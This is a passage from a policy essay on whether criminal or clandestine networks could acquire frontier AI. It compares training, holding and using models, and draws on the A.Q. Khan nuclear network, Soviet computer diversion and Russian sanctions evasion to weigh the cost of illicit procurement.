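# Could Criminal or Clandestine Networks Acquire Frontier AI?

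## What acquiring frontier AI means and who might try

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial-intelligence systems at a given date. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop these systems. They can write software, answer expert-level questions in science and law, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities are useful for fraud, extortion and breaking into computer networks. Governments restrict who may buy the specialised chips these systems need, and in June 2026 the United States briefly restricted who could use two of the systems. Trade restrictions tend to attract clandestine networks, which are groups of people and firms that hide who is buying, what they are buying or where it goes. Whether such a network could acquire frontier AI depends on what it is trying to acquire and who wants it.

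### How a model comes to exist

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce the weights. A team first gathers text, images and other data from across the internet, removes duplicates and harmful material, and puts the rest into a standard form. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, specialists refine the model with selected examples and a scheme that rewards good answers. This takes less computing power but a great deal of human labour.

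Training therefore requires data, skilled people and compute (processing power, and the chips that supply it). Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and running the model (inference) takes far less compute. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each fragment of text it reads or writes. At roughly two operations per weight, that is about 200 billion operations per fragment, which a modern AI chip can do in a tiny fraction of a second. Training repeats that calculation for trillions of fragments, along with a larger one that works out how each weight should change. The research group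 Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of by mid-2026, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The chipmaker AMD (2026) rates its MI355X chip at a peak of about 10^16 low-precision operations a second. Eight of these chips, working without pause at that peak, would need almost 200 years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training did. The same eight chips can run Kimi K3. Memory determines the minimum number of chips needed to run it, because all the weights have to be on the chips at once even though each fragment uses only a small share of them.

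AI companies still need enormous fleets of chips to run their models because they have so many customers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* measures those fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. A group that wants a model only for itself needs far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Even on the low estimate, a gang running a thousand agents around the clock would use about 0.003 per cent of that memory.

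### Training, holding and using

"Acquiring" a frontier model can mean training one, holding a copy of its weights, or using one that runs on someone else's computers. Whoever trains a model normally has its weights and can use it, but a group can hold or use a model without having trained one.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an example of a company that acquired a model by training its own. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes its R1 model, which had 671 billion weights and performed close to the frontier of its day, and cites commentary that credits the model's low cost partly to engineering ingenuity under American restrictions on chips. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers rent chips from specialised providers instead of owning them.

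AMD's work with Kimi K3 illustrates holding, because AMD got a working near-frontier model without training it. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's own description of the model, announces the release of the full weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, small enough for a portable hard drive. AMD loaded it onto eight of its own chips and tested the model on 1,319 school mathematics problems.

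The clearest case of use without possession is that of Anthropic's customers, who lost access to the American company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department had barred the company from giving foreigners access to the two models. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The customers had never had the weights, so they could not keep running the models themselves. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

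The developer's power to switch a model off is the main practical difference between holding a model and using someone else's. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, arranges forms of access along a spectrum, from systems that a company keeps for internal use, through access over the internet, to weights that anyone can download. Before anyone downloads the weights, the developer can watch how customers behave, change the filters, cancel an account or shut down the service. Afterward it can do none of these things to the downloaded copy, and whoever has the file can alter the model and pass it on. Renting access is the cheapest route for a criminal but also the most exposed, because the supplier may be watching and can cut him off in the middle of a job.

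### Export controls, licences and end users

The June directive was an export control, a government rule on what may leave the country, where it may go and who may have it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation because it restricted access to the models themselves. Where a control applies, the exporter needs a licence, which is official permission for a stated transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the American government's guide to its Export Administration Regulations, lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. A licence application, the National Law Review explains, has to describe the buyer's ownership and business as well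 as the goods. The Bureau defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, as distinct from the purchaser, who may be buying for somebody else, and from an intermediary, such as a freight forwarder, who only passes the goods along. A front company, which looks like an ordinary buyer but acts for a hidden one, can pose as the end user and then send the goods on.

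Export controls generally do not cover software that is already public. Because they govern exports, a buyer inside the United States who keeps the chips there and is not acting for someone abroad generally needs no export licence. This gap is of little use to a foreign government that wants the chips at home, but a criminal group may not care which country its chips are in.

### Four kinds of actor

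Some clandestine networks work for a state, which chooses, pays for and uses the goods, while the network gets them across a border. Others are smuggling businesses that will work for any paying client. A criminal enterprise acting for itself intends to be the end user. *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors*, a 2024 Brookings commentary, cites Mexican drug cartels that used advanced spyware to track journalists. It also cites the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel network, in which some evidence implicates a group from the former Soviet Union working without the Russian state. Ideological groups also want capabilities for themselves, but for a political or religious cause. Brookings' examples are Hamas, which has spied electronically on Israeli officials, and Boko Haram, which broke into a Nigerian government database to learn about intelligence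 personnel.

Most documented cases of illicit trade in advanced technology involve states or professional smugglers, so they are weaker evidence about other groups than they appear. When a state's network delivers a shipment of chips, the client already has a building, a power supply, engineers and time, and need not fear its own police. A criminal enterprise would have to find all of that while hiding from the authorities wherever it operates. A smuggling business earns a margin on the chips and is finished when the client pays, without having to use them. A successful delivery therefore shows that chips can cross a border, but it is very little evidence that the smuggler could have trained a model with them.

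Comparing a gang with states and smuggling businesses can also make the gang's purchase seem easier to detect than it would be. States tend to want chips in quantities that are hard to hide, and a smuggling business that trades for years leaves a long trail of invoices and shipping records. A gang that wanted eight chips for its own use would make one purchase. It could also hire professional smugglers, whose record is direct evidence of whether the smuggling step would work.

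Profit matters more to criminal enterprises than to ideological groups. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 study of secret tampering with AI systems, leaves financially motivated groups off its list of leading suspects because tampering pays poorly compared with stealing a model's weights or running ransomware. By the same reasoning, a criminal enterprise would pursue a frontier model only if it expected a better return than from its existing trades. An ideological group might persist with a project that loses money, but *AI Integrity* also notes that politically motivated groups are short of resources and that terrorist organisations risk retaliation severe enough to end their operations.

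The categories overlap when governments share what they have. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes two ways military skills reach groups outside the state. Fighters travel to war zones and learn there, or a government deliberately equips a proxy. Cartels have already gained skills with small piloted drones through conflict zones. So far these transfers have involved conventional skills, and the paper treats the transfer of AI capabilities as a future possibility. If a government gave a group a model, that group's success would be little evidence of what a group without a sponsor could do.

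### The test group

The discussion below tests each route to a frontier model on the same imagined buyer, the test group. This is a criminal enterprise with $1 billion to spend, skill in fraud and hacking, and no government protecting it. The budget is deliberately generous because Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a poorer group would fail on price alone, before the other obstacles could be examined. The lack of protection matters just as much, because a gang sheltered by a government is starting to become a state's network.

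Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many describe the people they worry about in vague phrases such as "well-resourced", or do not describe them at all. One exception, the start-up Magic, imagined a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Zhang proposes describing any adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The test group has ample money and is strong in one kind of technical skill, but it starts without engineers who have trained a large model. It would have to hire such people or find a route that does not need them. Zhang also uses a five-tier scale of attackers from the research organisation RAND, on which cybercrime syndicates occupy the middle tier, above lone professionals and below the operations of leading cyber-capable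 institutions.

### Two opposed expectations

One view holds that the scale of frontier AI keeps criminals out. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The chips come from a small number of factories, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, where Barnett thinks governments could track it. He adds that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and that even a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Developing a model also takes much more compute than the final training run, which accounted for a small share of the compute spent on research and development at the three companies Epoch AI compared. On this view, a criminal group with $1 billion could start developing frontier AI but could not afford to keep up.

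The opposite view is that criminals don't need to train a model because they can use existing ones. Brookings argued in 2024 that generative AI lowers the skill and staff that cybercrime requires, and noted that criminals could already buy tools such as WormGPT and FraudGPT on the dark web. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Latecomers also save on research, because they can learn from the leaders' results and skip many of the experiments. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, ranked second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 on one test of office work when it appeared, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

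Both sides' figures can be right, because one side measures the distance to the frontier and the other the cost of a fixed ability. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train could be matched three years later with about 2 × 10^25, which would cut a criminal's computing bill by more than 96 per cent. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would by then use about 6 × 10^28 operations, 125 times as many as the original model. The older model may be enough for a fraud ring that writes convincing messages, but thieves targeting a bank that defends its network with the newest model have more reason to want a frontier model.

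## How illicit procurement networks work

A government that cannot buy a controlled machine openly can pay other people to buy it. The people and firms who do this form a procurement network. The client pays for the goods. A broker finds someone who can supply them and takes a margin. A front company places the order in its own name. The supplier makes or sells the goods, with or without knowing who they are for. A shipper moves them, often through a third country, and a paymaster passes the client's money to everyone else. One person may fill several of these roles, and a broker may work for more than one client.

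*Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) describes how Alfred Hempel, a German trader, diverted about 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water, a material that some nuclear reactors need, in 1983. The shipment was meant for West Germany, but Hempel sent it through Switzerland and Dubai to India. He set up front companies as far away as Liberia to hide where his shipments came from.

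Unlike a thief, an illicit procurement network buys from a willing supplier, whom it deceives about the buyer, the use or the destination. Ordinary smugglers, such as drug traffickers, move contraband past customs to whoever will pay for it, whereas a procurement network buys particular goods for a particular client and often takes them through customs with papers that look correct. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) draws similar distinctions, separating lawful purchases from illegal trade that evades export controls, and both from espionage. Lawful and unlawful trade can be hard to tell apart in practice. Fitzpatrick, who edited *Nuclear Black Markets*, a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, points out that much of the trade it covers broke no explicit law because the traders used gaps in national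 rules.

### What Khan took and what he had to buy

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built the most notorious of these networks, and he began with theft. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. David Albright's *Peddling Peril* describes FDO as part of an important contractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium.

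Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous compound of uranium so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine has such a small effect, engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, which can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb.

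Officially, Khan's job gave him access only to confidential material. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, which drew on research by Dutch anti-nuclear activists, he saw top-secret files on every aspect of enrichment. In December 1975 he went home to Pakistan with copied designs. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, recalls a 1979 newspaper report that Khan had also taken lists of subcontractors. The lists may have been as useful as the designs, because they showed him which firms already knew how to make the parts.

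Montgomery notes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the plans Khan stole from Urenco were incomplete and inaccurate, and that Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans also did not convey the designers' tacit knowledge, such as their reasons for choosing one material over another.

Pakistan could not make many of the parts, so Khan bought them abroad. He wrote to former colleagues for technical information. Pakistani embassies in Europe helped with purchases and sent goods home in diplomatic bags. Fitzpatrick found that procurement agents often paid Western firms up to 50 per cent above the market price.

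Khan later sold other countries much of what he had learned to buy for Pakistan. Fitzpatrick counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did business with him. The operation started under state control but became largely a private criminal enterprise. One of the middlemen was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan through contracts to supply air-conditioning equipment to his laboratory. According to Tahir's account in the Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran. The Iranian side paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

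### Libya's order

Khan had first offered centrifuge technology to Libya in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official declined because the country lacked the people to run such a programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), records the meeting. Libya at first admitted only to contacts from 1995 onwards. It revised its account after members of the network gave the agency's inspectors a different story, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

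Libya returned to Khan in 1989 and reached an agreement with him by January 1991. It received design documents and some components for the older of his two centrifuge models, which the IAEA calls the L-1, but no complete machine. Libyan officials thought the information was worth less than they had paid for it. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya. The Libyans said this was the main reason the agreement went no further. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

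Libya tried again in 1995. Two years later the network delivered 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 Libya received two examples of a newer model, the L-2, and ordered 5,000 of them. It later raised the order to 10,000 and asked for all the supporting equipment, including piping, vacuum systems and drives.

The network had to work differently to fill an order of that size. Fitzpatrick explains that Libya wanted Khan to manufacture the components, assemble them elsewhere, and then install and operate the plant outside Tripoli. The terms would have kept Libya dependent on his advice for years. The network divided the manufacturing and shipping among companies and people in 13 countries, including Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. In another report, the IAEA judged that the network was "of decisive importance" to Libya's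 programme.

### The factory in Malaysia

Tahir placed part of the order with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a machining company near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. He presented the parts as components for the oil and gas industry. In April 2002, SCOPE hired a Swiss technical consultant, Urs Tinner, on Tahir's recommendation. Tinner set up the machines and was closely involved in production.

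Urs Tinner's father Friedrich, a mechanical engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. According to the Malaysian police, Friedrich obtained centrifuge components from several European companies and arranged for them to reach Libya through Dubai. He also helped to buy the machines for SCOPE, and a Swiss company owned by Urs's brother Marco imported others. Urs collected his drawings as soon as the staff had finished each component, saying that he was protecting trade secrets. He also erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk and his personnel file.

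SCOPE made the parts from 300 tonnes of aluminium, which it bought from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, Bikar Metal. Export rules did not cover that grade of metal in that form, so the purchase aroused no suspicion. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* reproduces delivery papers that list a tube 2.3 metres long. SCOPE made each such tube into two centrifuge casings. Between December 2002 and August 2003 the factory sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai. The police found no mention of Libya in SCOPE's records.

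The work was worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time, only a small part of what Libya spent. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments to the network, but the agency did not include a total in its 2008 report.

The police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company, and they relied heavily on Tahir, who had an interest in playing down his own role. Tahir also dated Libya's first approach to 1997, thirteen years after Khan's first offer, though he may not have known about the earlier meetings. The police's claim that SCOPE's managers did not know who the real customer was is still plausible, because Malaysia's own nuclear specialists could not say with confidence, from photographs of the finished parts, that they belonged to a centrifuge.

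### The *BBC China*

On 4 October 2003, officials searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers bound for Libya. The containers held about 25,000 aluminium parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The parts included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered.

The searchers knew what to look for. Montgomery writes that American and British intelligence agencies had known since at least 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and had infiltrated the network thoroughly enough to follow the parts from the factory. They let the business continue until it seemed dangerous. In November, CIA and MI6 officers took their information to the Malaysian police, and on 19 December Libya publicly gave up its weapons programme.

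Tahir claimed that the *BBC China* was also carrying aluminium castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier, and that these reached Libya despite the seizure. He said he sent electrical equipment there through Dubai two weeks later without any trouble. If he was telling the truth, even a closely watched network could deliver goods. Fitzpatrick reports that investigators had publicly identified some 40 of Khan's associates by 2007, but only a few were in prison.

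Libya got little for its money. Its engineers first completed a successful test of a single L-1 centrifuge in October 2000, three years after the first machines arrived. They began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none by April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons. For the L-2, it received large quantities of casings and fittings but none of the rotating parts needed to enrich uranium. The network also supplied a precision workshop, known as Machine Shop 1001, to make components that Libya could not obtain abroad. Libya discussed buying 20 tonnes of the uranium gas and received about two. It also acquired documents on nuclear weapon design, but the inspectors found no sign that anyone had used them.

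Libya would probably not have had a bomb by 2007 even if it had continued its programme, though Fitzpatrick argued that year that it might have. IAEA inspectors concluded that Libya lacked the ability to make weapon components, and four years would have been very little time to obtain 10,000 rotors, assemble the machines, and train people to run them.

### The VAX computers

A finished computer is much easier to divert than a uranium plant. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union wanted VAX computers, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. The United States and its allies restricted such sales through COCOM, a committee they set up in 1950 to coordinate their export controls.

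In November 1983, West German customs officers seized electronic and computer equipment in Hamburg. *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983) thanked the West German finance minister for their help and said that the goods had been on their way to the Soviet Union. Two weeks later, Swedish police and customs were watching four more crates in the port of Helsingborg, The Press reported in *Computer probe* (1983). Digital Equipment Corporation had apparently delivered the cargo to South Africa, which opened its own investigation. The seized VAX computers had by then passed through South Africa and Scandinavia.

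The US Defense Department ended up with them and, according to Tech Monitor, traded them to the Air Force for an old IBM machine, which it used to track export licences. A sign dedicated the new computer centre to the KGB for funding the project.

Time reported that Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, had been supplying the Soviet Union with electronics for more than a decade. In 1981 the US government put him on a list of customers who could not buy advanced technology. Between then and 1983 he still bought two VAX computers from Digital's West German subsidiary by ordering them in the name of Deutsche Integrated Time, a company he controlled. The computers then disappeared.

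The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) placed such deals within a much larger state programme. It did not name the organisation that had prepared it, but Gates, then the CIA's head of intelligence analysis, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that it was the CIA. The main finding, as summarised in the New York Times' *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some Arms* (1985), was that Soviet collectors worked systematically from a list of wanted Western technology. According to a declassified intelligence paper in the National Archives, a military-industrial commission in Moscow set the requirements, and the collectors included the KGB, military intelligence, the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Foreign Trade. The Soviet authorities regarded everything the collectors did for the commission as an intelligence operation,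 even an ordinary purchase.

Customs seizures probably understate how often illicit procurement succeeds, because they include only the deals that somebody caught. The CIA's 1985 account probably overstates it. Much of that account came from internal Soviet documents called the Farewell papers, and the National Academies warned that the officials who wrote them may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors. Neither source is a sound basis for estimating a success rate.

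Libya's centrifuges also required more work after delivery than the Soviet VAXes. Libya had to turn thousands of parts from many suppliers into a working plant, whereas Digital built the VAX as a complete commercial computer, which recipients needed staff to operate and maintain. AI chips are like the VAX in this respect, because buyers can get them already assembled into servers.

### Did supply controls make a difference?

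The longest argument about whether export controls work has been over nuclear weapons. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argued that a determined state does not need smugglers, because nearly any state can now build a basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or materials that export controls could reach. Kemp based this on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. A hidden centrifuge plant is also extremely difficult to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported his view that policymakers were wrong to think most countries' chances of getting a bomb depended on imports.

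Kemp had also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had faded during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering tools improved. More than a dozen countries on his list developed centrifuges independently, and some, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. He therefore favoured working on governments' motives instead of their access to equipment. He thought running a research programme was still hard. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions, and conceded that technology controls could worsen such weaknesses.

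Defenders of export controls usually make a more modest claim than the one Kemp attacks. A report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (U.S. Government Printing Office, 1994) accepted that controls could not completely block the spread of weapons, but said they could make a programme more expensive and difficult, which would give diplomacy and other measures time to work. Fitzpatrick adds that controls affect sellers as well as buyers. He argues that most suppliers will decide the business isn't worth it if the risks and costs rise far enough, although he expects that a determined client with enough money will usually find someone willing to sell.

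Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler machine for themselves needed two on average. Much of the four-year difference came from Khan's stolen plans rather than from export controls. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge but dropped it for his more complicated design, which forced it to change its plans for the whole enrichment programme. Iran and Libya had the same difficulties when they bought from him. Iran knew that the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

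Kemp cites Pakistan's experience as evidence that a capable state can do better without imports. Montgomery concludes from the same case that states that doubt their own engineers are attracted to shortcuts, and that a state that takes one becomes dependent on foreign parts. Export controls can then target its suppliers, and foreign intelligence agencies can learn about the programme from its orders. He considers the spread of Khan's centrifuges a net success for non-proliferation because it slowed Khan's clients and exposed their programmes.

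The clearest evidence that restrictions delayed Libya is the 1992 embargo, which left equipment sitting in Dubai. But this account comes from Libyan officials, who had every reason to blame outsiders, and Libya had already spent a decade failing to build a working centrifuge with a foreign expert's help. Controls seem to have delayed weak states that depended on imports much more than competent ones that could make their own machines. The dispute over controls is unlikely to end soon, having divided American nuclear specialists since 1945, as LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* observes.

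Kemp's argument also depends on the required technology staying the same. A centrifuge designed in the 1960s still enriches uranium well enough for a bomb, so ordinary industrial progress was bound to bring it within reach of more countries. A criminal group that wanted to stay at the AI frontier would not be helped by waiting for controlled technology to become ordinary, because the equipment it needed would keep changing.

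### What a criminal client would lack

Khan's network and the Soviet collectors worked for states. Pakistan's embassies carried goods that customs officers could not inspect, and Iraq, which ran its own large nuclear procurement network, used its security services to move money to suppliers. The test group would have no such help with shipping or payment, and it would also have to house and hide what it bought.

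The test group would have money, but perhaps not Libya's patience. Nearly twenty years passed between Khan's first offer and the seizure of the *BBC China*. In that time, Libya paid for documents that disappointed it and for South African pipes that never arrived, and clandestine buyers have little legal recourse. With $1 billion, the test group could absorb many losses of that size. Long delays would hurt it more, because it would be buying AI chips to make a profit, and the chips lose value as better ones appear.

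Tolerant jurisdictions are easier to find. Malaysian law did not control the parts that SCOPE made. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) found that both Malaysia and South Africa had failed to implement nuclear export controls adequately. According to Fitzpatrick, an Iranian official once boasted that "you can get anything you need from Dubai". Criminals can use front companies in loosely policed ports as readily as governments can.

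A criminal group's lack of state backing matters more for large purchases than for small ones. Libya's project needed the government's help because it aimed to build an industrial plant from parts. Mueller's purchases are a closer precedent for buying a handful of finished computers. He needed a company that was not on the blacklist and a seller who did not find out who controlled it. A criminal group skilled in fraud could probably arrange both.

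## What sanctions evasion costs the evader

Seizures and intelligence files provide little evidence of how often the Soviet collectors succeeded, or at what cost. Trade statistics provide better evidence for Russia since February 2022, when it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Western governments responded by banning the export to Russia of goods that had made up 36 per cent of its imports by value.

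Sanctions are restrictions, such as export bans, that governments place on a country, company or person. Sanctions evasion means getting round them unlawfully, usually by hiding the customer, the destination or the source of the money. Diversion is a narrower term that covers only the movement of goods. A Hong Kong distributor that buys Dutch chips for a local customer and ships them to Moscow has diverted them, while a banker who disguises the payment is helping with evasion but not diversion. A Chinese factory that sells its own bearings to Russia is often doing neither, because China has not joined the sanctions, although American rules also apply to some goods produced abroad.

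Western parts keep turning up in Russian weapons. *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024), from KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, looked at almost 2,800 foreign components from equipment that Ukraine had captured or destroyed. Such finds show that export controls have failed only if the goods also arrive in the quantity the buyer needs, at a price he can afford, on time and in working order.

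### How much arrives

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan keep a common list of 50 types of goods that matter most to Russia's weapons, from integrated circuits to machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia's imports of these goods fell to well under half of their earlier average just after the invasion. Chinese sellers had filled some of the gap by late 2022. Even so, the total value long stayed down by more than half, while Russia's arms factories needed more of all these goods. China's share of the imports rose from between 25 and 30 per cent before the war to about 75 per cent.

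Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data in 2022, so the researchers added up what other countries reported selling to it. This method misses sales from the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of the listed goods in 2023 but reports nothing, and it may miss others because governments under Western pressure have a reason to hide them. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than they estimated. Hilgenstock himself was more pessimistic in April 2024, when he and two colleagues wrote, according to Aris, that imports of battlefield goods had climbed back close to pre-war levels.

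In *Trade sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used Russian customs records to compare sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones, since the war's general disruption would affect both. Direct imports of the sanctioned goods fell by 55 per cent, or by 62 per cent according to the paper's non-technical summary. Purchases through third countries and from new suppliers made up part of the loss, but total imports of the sanctioned goods still fell by 27 per cent through 2023. Output at Russian firms that had depended on those imports fell by 14 per cent, and their competitors did not make up the difference.

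Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) give the best evidence for the other side in *Working Around Sanctions*. They found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost Western supply, by volume, for 73 per cent of the most sensitive product types. However, their count gives every product type equal weight, so full replacement of many cheap products can obscure shortfalls in a few expensive ones.

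Integrated circuits seem to have been especially hard for Russia to replace. Risinger and colleagues found that Russia used to buy them mainly from the Netherlands, for about $20 million a month in 2021 and $63 million that December, apparently to stockpile them. Hong Kong later became the largest supplier, but it sold barely as much as the Netherlands alone had. Russia was much more successful at replacing bearings and optical parts, which it bought from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its total imports of them probably fell very little.

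Some transshipment routes grew quickly. Emlinger and Lefebvre report that Russia's imports of sanctioned products from Turkey rose by 224 per cent and those from Armenia by 1,012 per cent, though from a low base. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) also found dramatic growth in exports from Central Asia and the Caucasus, but those regions still supplied only a moderate share of the total. Nobody can say how much passes through Hong Kong, Turkey or the Emirates, because they buy so many of the same goods for themselves.

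A route can also close suddenly. In 2023 India sold Russia a monthly average of between $1 million and $10 million of electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. By August the United States had given itself the power to punish foreign banks that handled such deals, and an American official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July. Risinger and colleagues attribute most of the drop to this threat, though they think the two governments' efforts to balance their growing trade also contributed. The timing supports their view of the threat, but this is only one episode.

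### What Russia pays

Russia's import bill can rise while it receives fewer goods. In *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, Ma (2025) reports that the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 per cent between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so the price about doubled. The price of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled. Emlinger and Lefebvre cite tapered roller bearings as a product that Russia had replaced successfully, but their chart shows import values in dollars, which reflect price as well as quantity.

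The bearing figures come from *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study by Korhonen and Simola (2025) that used other countries' detailed records of exports to Russia. Controlled goods from China cost Russia 87 per cent more in 2024 than in 2021, while the price of similar Chinese goods sold elsewhere rose by 9 per cent, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026). Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* adds that the study concentrated on machinery and mechanical appliances, so the 87 per cent is only a rough guide to the change in chip prices.

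The second edition of the Kyiv tracker, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), has the newest figures. It divides the value of each month's trade by the number of items, caps extreme prices, and compares Russia's price with what others paid. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times as much per item as China's other customers did. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia's mark-up over the world price was below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently.

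| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and Simola | Price of controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia, 2021 and 2024 | 87% higher |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Price of the most sensitive goods, same product and country of origin, before and after the invasion | 122% higher |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Russia's price from China in 2025 and the price China's other customers paid | About 300% higher |
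| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Russia's price from all suppliers and the world price, most of the war | Less than 50% higher |

The first two rows measure a change over time and the last two measure a gap between buyers, so the results can differ widely without contradicting each other. None of the rows isolates the effect of the controls. In 2021, Russia was already paying China more than other customers did, perhaps because it wanted better versions of the same products or bought in small lots. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes, and they found no immediate jump in the Chinese mark-up after the United States threatened foreign banks in December 2023.

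Most of the extra money appears to go to the sellers. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia had switched to cheaper countries, whose goods were probably of lower quality. Before the war, goods from the countries that later imposed sanctions had cost 78 per cent more than goods from elsewhere. Freight and insurance had become more expensive, particularly for the most sensitive goods, but this explained only part of the price increase. The cost of passing Western goods through intermediaries did not explain the rest. The most likely cause is that sellers who stayed in the Russian market faced less competition and raised their margins.

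A clandestine network might escape much of that mark-up. Chinese exporters charge Russian customers more because they know those customers have few alternatives. A front company that passes for an ordinary business in an unrestricted country can pay the ordinary price, and its hidden client then pays the broker for the risk. Khan's agents often paid up to 50 per cent over the market price, which may be a better guide to that cost than the mark-up Russian customers pay.

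### Delays and bad parts

Nobody seems to have measured how long controls delay a typical order. For Russia as a whole, the sharpest shortage lasted for most of 2022, until Chinese suppliers took over. The stockpile of Dutch chips presumably softened it.

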